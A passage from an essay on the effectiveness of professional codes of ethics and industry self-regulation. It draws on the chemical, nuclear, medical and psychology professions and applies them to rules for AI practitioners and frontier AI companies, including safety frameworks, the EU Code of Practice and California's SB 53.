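The experiment predates today's commercial large language models, and later research has not settled the question. *Codes of ethics in IT* (2025) still describes the effectiveness of IT codes as underexplored. According to Baldwin (2025), research on how AI practitioners understand ethical principles has relied mostly on interviews and literature reviews. Interviews can show whether engineers know a principle, but not whether it changes what they build.

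A small 2026 experiment did measure what people built. In *Eliciting fairness via micro-ethics embedded interfaces for machine learning workflows*, 34 participants had ten minutes to build a model from American mortgage data with a simplified tool. One group saw a notice when they selected a sensitive attribute such as race or gender, and later saw charts explaining how their model worked. The other group saw only how well their model performed. The first group used significantly fewer sensitive attributes.

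A reminder at the moment of decision may therefore change what practitioners do even when a document read beforehand does not. But the study is too small to be strong evidence, and its design can't separate the effect of the notice from that of the charts. Leaving out race also doesn't guarantee a fair model, because other information, such as where an applicant lives, can indirectly reveal race.

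An AI company could run a more convincing test by training randomly chosen teams in a new code several months before the rest, then comparing how often the two groups delay a release to investigate a failed safety test.

### Having a code and enforcing it

Researchers have studied company codes far more than professional ones. Kaptein and Schwartz, in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, found 79 empirical studies. About 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak effect, 33% found no significant effect and 14% had mixed results. One found that codes could be counterproductive.

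The studies measured very different things, from fraud and child labour to a company's reputation, so these figures cannot be read as the odds that a code will work. 61% of the studies relied on people's perceptions. In one Canadian survey, 68 of the 100 companies that responded thought their code had increased profits, which is stronger evidence of their confidence in the code than of anyone's behaviour.

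Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems. In a 1979 experiment, Hegarty and Sims asked 165 business students to decide whether to pay kickbacks. Students who had received a letter from the company's president supporting ethical behaviour acted more ethically than those whose letter did not mention ethics. If a few words from a company's leadership can have this effect, the comparison group in the software experiment may already have had most of the benefit a code could bring.

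A company's actions after writing its code seem to matter more than the text. Kaptein and Schwartz cite a study of 101 employees at two hotels, which found that codes had no value without other supporting measures. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that strongly enforcing a code reduces unethical behaviour, according to *Good apples in good barrels*. Their results are less consistent on whether merely having a code does so.

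The finding on enforcement comes from a small number of studies, and companies that enforce their codes may also hire more carefully or have better managers, which could explain the result. It is still the most encouraging finding in this literature, but it offers little reassurance about psychiatry, where hardly any national society seems to enforce a code.

*Good apples in good barrels* adds that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do. Enforcement may therefore have the least effect on less conscientious people, whose conduct is the greatest concern for a profession.

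### Can a profession legislate ethics?

The philosopher John Ladd argued in 1985 that the idea of a code of professional ethics was confused. *Objections to and Mischievous Side Effects of Codes of Ethics* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2015) summarises his main objection, which is that a profession that writes a code mistakes law-making, which consists of setting and enforcing rules, for ethics, which consists of deliberation and argument. Ladd also thought codes were useless in practice, because the people who most need one will ignore it and everyone else already knows how to behave.

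Lichtenberg (1996), in *What Are Codes of Ethics For?*, replies that laws against murder also restrict people's autonomy, and nobody thinks this is a good reason to repeal them. If Ladd only objects to the word "ethics", a profession can call its document a code of conduct. She agrees that it is better to do the right thing for the right reason, but thinks that for most purposes the public mainly needs people to comply. This seems right for any occupation whose members can seriously harm others. For example, a healthy dissident in a Soviet hospital would have been glad to be released, even if his psychiatrist did it only to avoid punishment.

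Lichtenberg answers Ladd's second objection by pointing out that most people are neither saints nor villains. They do wrong when the temptation is strong, the harm seems slight and they are unlikely to suffer consequences. Some have never properly described to themselves what they are doing. Her example is a professor who regularly makes passes at his students and has never thought of this as violating his responsibilities. A code can make such self-deception harder, but only if it is specific. The American Medical Association once condemned only "sexual misconduct", which let each doctor assume that the term didn't cover his or her own conduct. It later stated that any sexual contact during the doctor-patient relationship was misconduct. Similarly, an engineer who drops an embarrassing test result from a safety report may think she is just tidying up until she reads a rule that defines such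 omissions as concealment.

The software experiment does not refute Lichtenberg's argument, because she is describing a slow change in how people see their conduct, which a single questionnaire could not detect. But she has no measurements to support her claim. Her main example is the change in attitudes to sexual harassment, and laws, lawsuits and public protest all contributed to that.

Her case for sanctions has better empirical support. American state supreme courts adopt a code for lawyers as a binding rule, and lawyers who break it can lose the right to practise. The American Medical Association can only expel a doctor from membership, although a state licensing board may use the association's code as evidence of proper standards.

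Lichtenberg's most original argument is that a code can change the value of what one person does. People are more willing to do the right thing if it requires little sacrifice and achieves a lot, and both often depend on how many others do the same. A firm that gives up a dubious kind of advertising loses customers to its rivals, but if they all give it up, none is at a disadvantage. Suppose an AI engineer refuses to approve a model she has not had time to test. If her colleagues would approve it, she risks her job and the company releases the model anyway. If they would all refuse, the company has to wait for the tests, and it cannot easily dismiss them all.

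This could make a code useful even to engineers who already know what is right, which answers Ladd. But they would have to know the rule and expect their colleagues to follow it. Most of the nurses in the European study didn't know what their code required, so they could not have relied on each other to follow it.

The philosopher Norman Bowie asked in the title of a 1979 essay whether business codes were "window dressing" or a legitimate alternative to government regulation. Bloch and colleagues list him among the critics who think codes fail to improve moral behaviour. Kaptein and Schwartz credit the charge of window dressing to other writers, and cite a later work by Bowie for the view that codes protect a company's reputation. The two views are compatible, since a code that improves a company's reputation without changing its conduct is window dressing. Outsiders could check for this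 by looking for cases in which a company gave up revenue, or disciplined somebody senior, because its code required it.

Bloch and colleagues reply to the critics that a code should be judged by the purposes of those who wrote it. One of these is professional solidarity, which is a poor measure of success from a patient's point of view. The Soviet delegates in Honolulu who dismissed the charges of political abuse, for example, had plenty of solidarity.

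Another purpose is "moral sensitivity", by which Bloch and colleagues mean the habit of turning to moral principles when a difficult case arises, such as when a psychiatrist is considering compulsory treatment. To develop this habit, they would give every trainee a copy of the code at a ceremony, discuss the code in newsletters and at conferences, and invite members to propose amendments. This is more promising than handing out a document and hoping people read it. The nurses complained that their teachers had only skimmed the codes, and the Italians show that a profession can do better. But most of the specialists in the drug-company survey also knew their guidelines, and the survey could not link that knowledge to how they behaved.

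## When has self-regulation worked, and when has it failed?

If enforcing a code matters more than having one, self-regulation depends on whether colleagues and competitors will punish each other for breaking it. American nuclear operators have done this fairly well since 1979, but American chemical companies mostly haven't. British doctors lost control of their regulator because the public stopped trusting them to discipline each other, and American psychologists let a powerful employer help write their rules.

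### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of every chemical company. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

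Canadian companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association adopted it a few years later. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on emissions. Companies chose their own targets. The code on pollution required them to keep reducing waste, but a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone.

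King and Lenox tested whether informal pressure was enough without formal sanctions. They used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each substance by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. This let them compare members of the programme with similar companies outside it.

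The members started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved more slowly. The difference in pace disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme made members worse. But none of their tests showed members improving faster. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, and after 1990 non-members began to improve faster while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies that had not joined.

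Membership had let careless companies look careful. However, the codes covered more than emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different statistical method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents. A plausible reason the programme did better on accidents than on emissions is that an explosion wrecks a company's own plant, whereas releasing a little more solvent each year costs the company almost nothing.

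The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, later tightened the rules by requiring every member, from 2005, to have independent auditors certify its management system. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King welcomed this change and wrote that the industry's reforms seemed to have had a positive effect. But the pollution research he cited came out in 2005, too early to test the new audits.

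Later studies of the audits were disappointing. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed small benefits. But the auditors mainly checked that a company had procedures for setting and reviewing its goals, which it could have even if the goals were easy to meet.

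The industry has kept the system. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that auditors visit nearly 1,200 plants and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. The council does not compare this with the record of non-members, the comparison that embarrassed it in 2000. According to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Canada and U.S. Chemistry Leaders Strengthen Responsible Care® through MOU* (2026), the association adopted the American certification in February 2026 as the only certification route for its own members, although the programme was invented in Canada.

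### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to enforce its own as well. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gave the first in-depth account of the change that followed. The companies were hostages in the sense that another accident at any plant could have ended the business for all of them.

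The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. At that time INPO sent a team of about 20 people to every nuclear site every two years. Some were permanent inspectors, and others worked at rival plants. They analysed the site's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks at the site, where they watched the operators deal with simulated emergencies. INPO gave each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5.

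Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A plant with a 5 had to shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, INPO publicly congratulated only the sites with a 1.

Poor grades also raise a site's insurance premiums, which the utilities pay to a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and would probably lose its cover.

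Embarrassment and insurance were not always enough. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and arranged more meetings, but the plant kept running until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, ordered it to shut down in 1987. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's power over the industry dates largely from this case, though it had needed the regulator's help.

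The regulator still backs up INPO's oversight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, says that INPO tells a plant's managers to report any breach of federal rules it learns of, and must make sure the regulator hears of it if they don't. INPO now also monitors plants continuously and gives the insurer copies of its evaluations, which the insurer could previously read only at INPO's office. It can suspend a member that refuses to cooperate.

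American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since the 1980s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns, and radiation doses to workers are near their lowest ever. INPO credits itself with much of this improvement in the part of the 2026 report that it wrote. It also acknowledges there that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, and that the industry is struggling to meet its target of halving the number of serious events.

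It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American nuclear utility belongs to it, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. The government also tightened its rules after 1979, and utilities have a commercial reason to prevent faults because they lose a great deal of money whenever a reactor stops. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed. INPO started special inspections for this kind of corrosion the following year.

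INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge its work, and people who live near a plant cannot look up its grade. INPO argues that staff would not speak frankly if the reports were public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has questioned whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial.

### British doctors after Bristol and Shipman

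British doctors faced a stronger penalty than either industry, because the General Medical Council has had the power to strike them off the medical register since 1858. But although Parliament created the council by statute, it let the profession run it, and doctors held a large majority of the seats for most of the council's history.

Two scandals ended this arrangement. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, 30 to 35 more children under one died after heart surgery between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. An anaesthetist had raised concerns years before the council took up the case. In 1998 it found three doctors guilty of serious professional misconduct and struck off two of them. Sir Donald Irvine, then the council's president, told the Bristol Inquiry that many people saw the council and the medical royal colleges as "unduly protective of doctors rather than patients".

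The other scandal involved Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester who murdered about 250 patients. In 1976 a court had convicted him of drug offences, and the council had let him off with a warning. Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the public inquiry, wrote in her December 2004 report on the regulation of doctors that the "old culture of protecting the interests of doctors lingers on", according to The Independent's *Shipman report finds doctors put own interests ahead of patients*. She wanted a separate body to hear disciplinary cases, and a majority of council seats for people from outside medicine, who then held 40%.

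The council resisted some of the criticism, but in November 2006 it proposed equal numbers of doctors and lay members (CMAJ, 2007). A month earlier, *Good Doctors, Safer Patients* (2006), an editorial in a hospital doctors' journal, had argued that the public's suspicion of the medical majority was unfair but still made the council less effective, which was a practical reason to give up that majority. When a regulator acquits a doctor, it has to convince the patient's family that the decision was honest, and a panel of the doctor's colleagues will find that difficult even when the decision is right.

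Parliament changed the law in 2008. Since January 2009, half the council's members have been lay people, and doctors no longer elect any of them. A tribunal service has heard disciplinary cases since 2012. It operates separately from the council's investigators but remains part of the council. The council can appeal against the tribunal's decisions, and in March 2026 the government proposed to keep and expand that right. Doctors' organisations condemned the proposal (Tanner, 2026, *GMC reform plans condemned as 'betrayal' that won't fix 'broken regulator'*).

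The reforms clearly took control away from doctors, but their effect on patients is less certain. Doctors have also had to prove every five years that they are fit to practise, and hospitals now publish more data on deaths, which makes the effect of lay members hard to isolate. A different council might not have stopped Shipman either. He escaped detection mainly because he could certify his victims' deaths himself, and a lay member reading his file in 1976 would have seen a young doctor with a drug problem.

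### American psychologists and the Pentagon

The American Psychological Association, which is separate from the American Psychiatric Association, had a detailed code and an ethics committee that could expel members. Its self-regulation still failed, beginning with the wording of the code. Under the 1992 version, a psychologist whose ethical duties conflicted with the law had to make the conflict known and try to resolve it responsibly. In 2002 the association added that if this failed, the psychologist could obey the law, regulations or "other governing legal authority". A military psychologist could read this as permission to follow orders. The Declaration of Hawaii, by contrast, had required psychiatrists to refuse a third party's unethical demands.

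By 2005, newspapers had reported that psychologists were advising interrogators at the American prison at Guantánamo Bay, where some detainees had suffered serious abuse. The American Psychological Association set up a task force on ethics and national security. Six of the task force's nine voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence agencies. The task force met for one weekend that June and concluded that psychologists could ethically assist interrogations if they took no part in torture or cruel treatment. The association's board used emergency powers to approve the report within days, without waiting for its larger governing council to vote.

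The ban on torture was weaker than it sounded. The task force did not tie it to international law, and the government's lawyers had defined torture so narrowly that interrogators could use methods most people would call torture. The guidelines also lacked examples of forbidden techniques, so a psychologist asked whether guards could keep a detainee awake for several nights would have found no clear answer in them.

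The American Psychiatric Association took a harder line in 2006, telling its members not to participate directly in interrogations. The Pentagon responded that it would rely on psychologists instead. The psychiatrists' refusal therefore achieved little while psychologists were willing to do the work, as Lichtenberg's argument about collective refusal would predict.

In 2014, after a journalist had published emails between the association and government officials, its board hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. He reported in July 2015 that association officials, above all the ethics director Stephen Behnke, had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the guidelines loose enough that they restricted the department no more than its own rules already did. Hoffman thought the association officials mainly wanted to win favour with the department, which employed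 many psychologists and had helped the profession to grow. He concluded that they had good reason to suspect that interrogations were abusive and had avoided asking, but he did not find that they had known about the abuse. He also found no evidence that the association's 2002 change to its rule on law and orders was meant to help interrogators.

Behnke and several former military psychologists sued Hoffman, his law firm and the association for defamation over the report in 2017. They argued that Hoffman had ignored policies against abuse that the military had adopted by 2005, and that matching the guidelines to those policies was a way to prevent torture, not permit it. The association's division of military psychologists made similar criticisms. If the critics are right about the policies, the officials look much less sinister. But that doesn't justify letting Defense Department staff help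 write the limits on what psychologists could do for the department.

The association enforced its code no better than it had drafted it. It received a complaint about John Leso, an army psychologist who had advised on interrogations at Guantánamo, and closed it after almost seven years without bringing charges. In a 2008 referendum, 59% of the members who voted chose to bar psychologists from prisons that violated international law, unless they worked for the detainees or for human rights. The association accepted the ban as policy but did not make it an enforceable part of the code. In 2010 it amended the 2002 rule so that nobody could use it to defend a violation of human rights.

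A month after Hoffman's report, the American Psychological Association's council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from national security interrogations. By the end of 2015, the military had withdrawn psychologists from this work at Guantánamo. A clear rule changed what the military asked of psychologists, but it came more than a decade after the worst abuses.

The Defense Department got guidelines it could accept without having to bribe anyone, because the task force was full of people who worked for it, officials valued its goodwill, and the wording was vague enough to cover its existing practice. The same could easily happen to a code for AI practitioners, because nearly all the people who know most about training large models work for AI companies or recently did. A drafting committee needs their knowledge, but it could hear them as witnesses and let others vote.

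### The conditions for success

| Scheme | Who checked | Heaviest penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The companies themselves | Expulsion, which the association did not use | No faster cuts in emissions, but probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors | Expulsion | No detectable benefit from the audits |
| INPO | Its own staff and rival plants' employees | Loss of insurance, or closure by the regulator | Large improvement, partly due to other causes |
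| General Medical Council before 2009 | A council on which doctors had the majority | Loss of the right to practise | Doctors lost their majority |
| American Psychological Association before 2015 | Its ethics committee | Expulsion | Loose rules, and no charges in the Leso case |

Four cases cannot prove which conditions make self-regulation work. They are all famous, so they may not be typical, and INPO differed from Responsible Care in several ways at once. INPO dealt with 26 utilities, while King and Lenox counted about 1,500 chemical companies. Government regulation also limited competition between utilities, so a plant that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers. The cases are more useful for showing that some popular remedies are not enough by themselves.

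A shared reputation is one of these. Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusted or considered unsafe, so a bad reputation seems to get companies to start regulating themselves. But the chemical and nuclear industries both had bad reputations, and self-regulation had very different results in each. King and Lenox point out that a fisherman who overfishes soon catches less, whereas pollution hurts a chemical company's reputation only if people notice it. The company can therefore protect itself by improving its image. King later found that Responsible Care had raised chemical companies' share prices by making the public less worried.

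The audits after 2005 suggest that outside inspection is not enough without a demanding standard to inspect against. INPO's teams, for example, watch operators handle a simulated emergency, a test that a badly trained crew will fail however good its paperwork is.

The need for a credible penalty has better support. King considers such a penalty the most important condition, and INPO's insurance arrangement is a good example. But companies that agree to punish a competitor may break antitrust law, which is one reason the chemical association was so lenient. The British case also shows that a severe penalty achieves little if the people who control it are reluctant to use it on their colleagues.

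The evidence is strongest for having a public regulator in reserve. Peach Bottom stayed open until the government closed it, and the Deepwater Horizon commission gives two examples of what can happen without such a regulator. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American financial markets, let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008 as "fundamentally flawed", after the banks badly underestimated their exposure to a fall in house prices. Power companies persuaded the government to rely on a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. The commission chose these examples to support its case, but it would be hard to find an equally dangerous industry that has policed itself well for decades without a regulator.

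The commission also insisted that an industry's safety body be separate from its lobbyists. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power, partly because this would damage its credibility, whereas the association that runs Responsible Care lobbies for chemical companies. The commission therefore urged oil companies to keep their new safety institute apart from the American Petroleum Institute, which had a long record of opposing stricter safety rules. Two months later, the American Petroleum Institute announced that it would set up the industry's Center for Offshore Safety.

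## What rules do AI developers have now?

The heaviest penalty a computing society can impose on an AI engineer is expulsion, which doesn't affect engineers who never joined one. AI companies can face heavier penalties. Until recently their main safety rules were their own promises, but the European Union and three American states have passed laws that make some of those promises binding. General laws, such as those on fraud and privacy, apply to both engineers and companies.

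### The computing societies' codes

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) wrote the code of ethics that McNamara and colleagues tested on software developers. Two other large societies have codes that could apply to AI practitioners: the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which covers engineering more broadly, and BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT (formerly the British Computer Society).

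ACM's code is the most specific about AI. ACM (2018) calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently while people use it, or not deploy it. They must also report to "appropriate parties" anything that might result in major risk.

ACM adopted this clause four years before the release of ChatGPT, but it suits large language models, because their developers often discover abilities they did not predict. The clause resembles the Declaration of Hawaii's duty to stop programmes that go wrong, and is similarly vague, since it doesn't specify how often "frequent" is or who judges the result. It is also hard to apply when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then copy the model, and the company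 cannot withdraw it if a later assessment goes badly.

Other clauses deal with pressure from employers. The ACM code makes an engineer's own ethical judgement the "final guide" on whether to accept an assignment. Engineers should report signs of danger, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing, though the code warns that careless reports can also do harm. They may disclose confidential information to the proper authorities if it is evidence that someone has broken the law or the code. But a court hearing a dispute over a confidentiality agreement would apply the law and would not have to accept this exception.

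IEEE's members promise to put public safety first and to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public", according to the text of its code on an Idaho State University website. In 2017 IEEE added "intelligent systems" to the code, but only in a clause about helping people understand new technologies and their effects on society. AI practitioners therefore have a stronger obligation under the general duty of disclosure than under the clause that mentions their field.

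The BCS (2022) code of conduct does not mention AI, but several of its rules are relevant. Members must not misrepresent or withhold information about how a product performs, unless they have a lawful duty of confidentiality. AI companies commonly have confidentiality agreements with their staff, so this exception could excuse an engineer who stays silent about a failed safety test, but not one who misreports the result. If an employer's instructions conflict with a member's professional judgement, the member must point out the likely risks. The Declaration of Hawaii went further and told psychiatrists to refuse unethical demands.

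BCS also states that its code governs the individual, not "the nature of the business". A member who trains a dangerous model competently and honestly for a reckless company may therefore have a good defence, although the code requires due regard for public wellbeing. According to BCS's *Code of Conduct Working Group ToR* (2024), a working group was to compare the code and the disciplinary rules with standards elsewhere in IT and engineering. The clauses on BCS's website do not mention AI.

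ACM addresses its code to everyone in computing, including students and anyone who uses the technology "in an impactful way", but it can discipline only its members. It had nearly 100,000 members when the code came out, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. An engineer can work at an AI company without ever joining any of the three societies.

### What happens after a complaint

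Under the procedure that ACM had in August 2022, people normally had to complain within 180 days of a violation. If an engineer deleted a bad result from a safety report in January and a colleague found out in September, the colleague would be too late unless the chair of the ethics committee made an exception. IEEE's bylaws (2022) allow five years from the misconduct, or from its discovery if nobody could reasonably have discovered it sooner. The longer limit suits AI better, because people may discover a model's faults long after its release.

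The chair of ACM's committee can decline a complaint, for instance if another organisation has a "more substantial interest" in the matter or if the matter is the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation. A serious accident involving an AI company would probably meet at least one of these conditions. If the case goes ahead, ACM's chief executive arranges an inquiry, which should take about six months. The chair can then recommend anything from a letter of admonishment to expulsion.

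Members who reject the recommendation can have a hearing before ACM's Council, where three-quarters of all Council members must support a penalty. ACM may instead offer them a panel of three, two of whom must agree. In 2022 ACM's president decided appeals alone, but an Appeals Committee now handles them.

One possible penalty is a ban on publishing with ACM, which could hurt an academic more than expulsion. The ban would matter less to most people who build large models, because ACM does not run leading machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS.

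Anyone can complain about an IEEE member. If the ethics committee takes up the case, a hearing board needs a two-thirds vote to find misconduct, and the Board of Directors must confirm the finding by the same margin. The directors can reduce the hearing board's recommended penalty but cannot increase it. In choosing a penalty, both bodies must consider how serious the conduct was and how much it harmed IEEE's interests. They can consider other factors, but the bylaws do not list harm to the public among them. In its overview *Member Conduct Committee*, IEEE describes much of the committee's work as preventive, such as recommending ethics courses.

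BCS requires members to notify it immediately if they learn that another member has broken the code, while ACM only asks them to consider doing so. A strict duty to report is useful where colleagues would otherwise protect each other, but members can avoid it by leaving BCS, which does them little harm if their employer doesn't care about membership.

ACM keeps its disciplinary proceedings as confidential as it can, though it may announce the outcome to its members. Communications of the ACM reports that some people think a society so central to computing should disclose more about the violations it finds. Their case is strong where public safety is at stake. An AI company that hires an expelled engineer may never learn of the expulsion, and outsiders can't tell whether ACM has ever disciplined anyone for unsafe work on AI.

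Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how well the societies investigate. They have no legal power to seize an employer's emails or test records, so in the case of the deleted result, ACM would have to rely on what the company and its staff chose to hand over.

### Why software engineers have no licence

Losing a state licence would be a heavier penalty than expulsion from a professional society. American states license civil engineers, and one who negligently approves plans for a bridge may lose the right to approve others. In 1998 Texas became the first state to recognise software engineering as a field for licensing. No exam in the subject existed, so the state's engineering board could at first license experienced engineers based on their records and references.

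In 1999 ACM's Council opposed licensing software engineers, resolving that it was premature and would not solve the problems of software quality and reliability. Experts had not agreed on what knowledge would show that a person could write safe software, so a licence might give the public false confidence. The general engineering exams also covered subjects such as thermodynamics, which most programmers never use. In 2000 ACM withdrew from a joint project with the IEEE Computer Society to develop software engineering as a profession, because it thought the project had become too closely tied to licensing.

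The computer scientist David Parnas was among those who disagreed. He thought that many people were writing critical software without the basic knowledge an engineer should have, and that licensing could at least set a minimum standard.

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which sets the American licensing exams for engineers, introduced one in software engineering in 2013. It attracted only 81 candidates in its first five sittings, and the council discontinued it after April 2019. Few programmers had any reason to take it, because most states don't require a licence for engineers who work on their own employer's products, as the staff of AI companies do. The licence mattered mainly to people who offered engineering services directly to the public.

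Canadian provinces license software engineers, but they have struggled to control even the job title. In 2023 Alberta changed its law so that technology workers without a licence could call themselves software engineers.

ACM's objection is stronger for AI, because researchers still disagree about how to make a large language model safe, and an exam written this year could be out of date in two years. However, ACM is objecting to licences as proof of competence. States also use licences to remove dishonest people from an occupation, and recognising a falsified test result doesn't require an agreed body of knowledge. A register would avoid most of ACM's objection if anyone could join without an exam but a tribunal could remove people for serious misconduct.

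### Britain's plan for a new profession

In its response to the British government's AI plans, BCS recommended a more demanding rule, under which AI practitioners would have to register professionally, ideally with chartered status, a qualification for experienced members of a profession. The public seems to like the idea. In a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults that BCS drew on, 85% agreed that IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to join a public register, according to the Engineering Council's *AI professionals should be professionally registered reveals new BCS report* (2025). But BCS would gain members and influence from such a rule, and survey respondents do not have to consider what a register would cost or whom it would exclude.

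The government has chosen a narrower and voluntary scheme. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised to bring together a group to draft a code of ethics for AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are safe and work as intended. A minister announced the group, the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, in June 2026. BCS leads it, and the other members include the national standards body and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society.

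According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium's first-year tasks, besides the code, are to design a registration process, define the skills practitioners need and work out what information they need from the companies they assess. About 12,500 people worked in the British assurance market in 2024.

This could become the first professional register specifically for people who assess AI. It would resemble a register of financial auditors and would leave out the engineers who build the models. An assessor who was refused registration could still work, unless clients, insurers or the government began to insist on registered assessors. The work on access to information may prove more important than the code, because an honest assessor can't do much with a model the company won't let them test.

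### Promises by companies

Before governments legislated, some scholars hoped private rules would help. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in the UCLA Law Review in 2019, the law professor Sonia Katyal (2026) argued that people could not rely on the state alone because American legislators were too reluctant to deal with biased algorithms. She proposed that companies use codes of conduct and statements of their systems' likely impact, along with protection for whistleblowers.

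In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the first prominent promises about the most advanced models, as voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have experts inside and outside the company test their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to publish their systems' capabilities and limitations. Eight more companies joined that September. The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments.

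At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China, made more specific promises. Each would publish a safety framework describing the risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a stated threshold. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

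Anthropic had published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In a typical framework, the company describes a dangerous ability, such as giving a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon, and then tests each new model for signs of it. If the model has the ability, or the company cannot rule it out, the company must add safeguards before release, such as filters that block certain answers and stronger protection against theft.

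Such a framework is more precise than most of what the computing societies ask for, and outsiders can compare a company's conduct with it. But the company chooses the threshold, designs the test, interprets the result and can rewrite the framework. American chemical companies had similar freedom when they set their own targets under Responsible Care.

Some companies have also written rules for their models. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house AI, intended to keep future systems under human control, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). A code of this kind describes how a model should behave and doesn't replace rules for the people who train it.

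### The European code of practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but it explains in detail how companies can fulfil legal duties that the EU's AI Act states only broadly. These duties took effect in August 2025 and apply to companies that supply general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners.

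The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train is one of them. Signatories must write a safety framework, assess each model's risks before release and report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death.

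Companies that refuse to sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Meta refused, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but doesn't guarantee it. The European Commission must also take a signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine suppliers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

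The arrangement addresses one of the strongest complaints about voluntary codes, that careless companies can stay out. It also keeps technical details out of a statute that would take years to amend.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework and review it every year. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The framework has to cover catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

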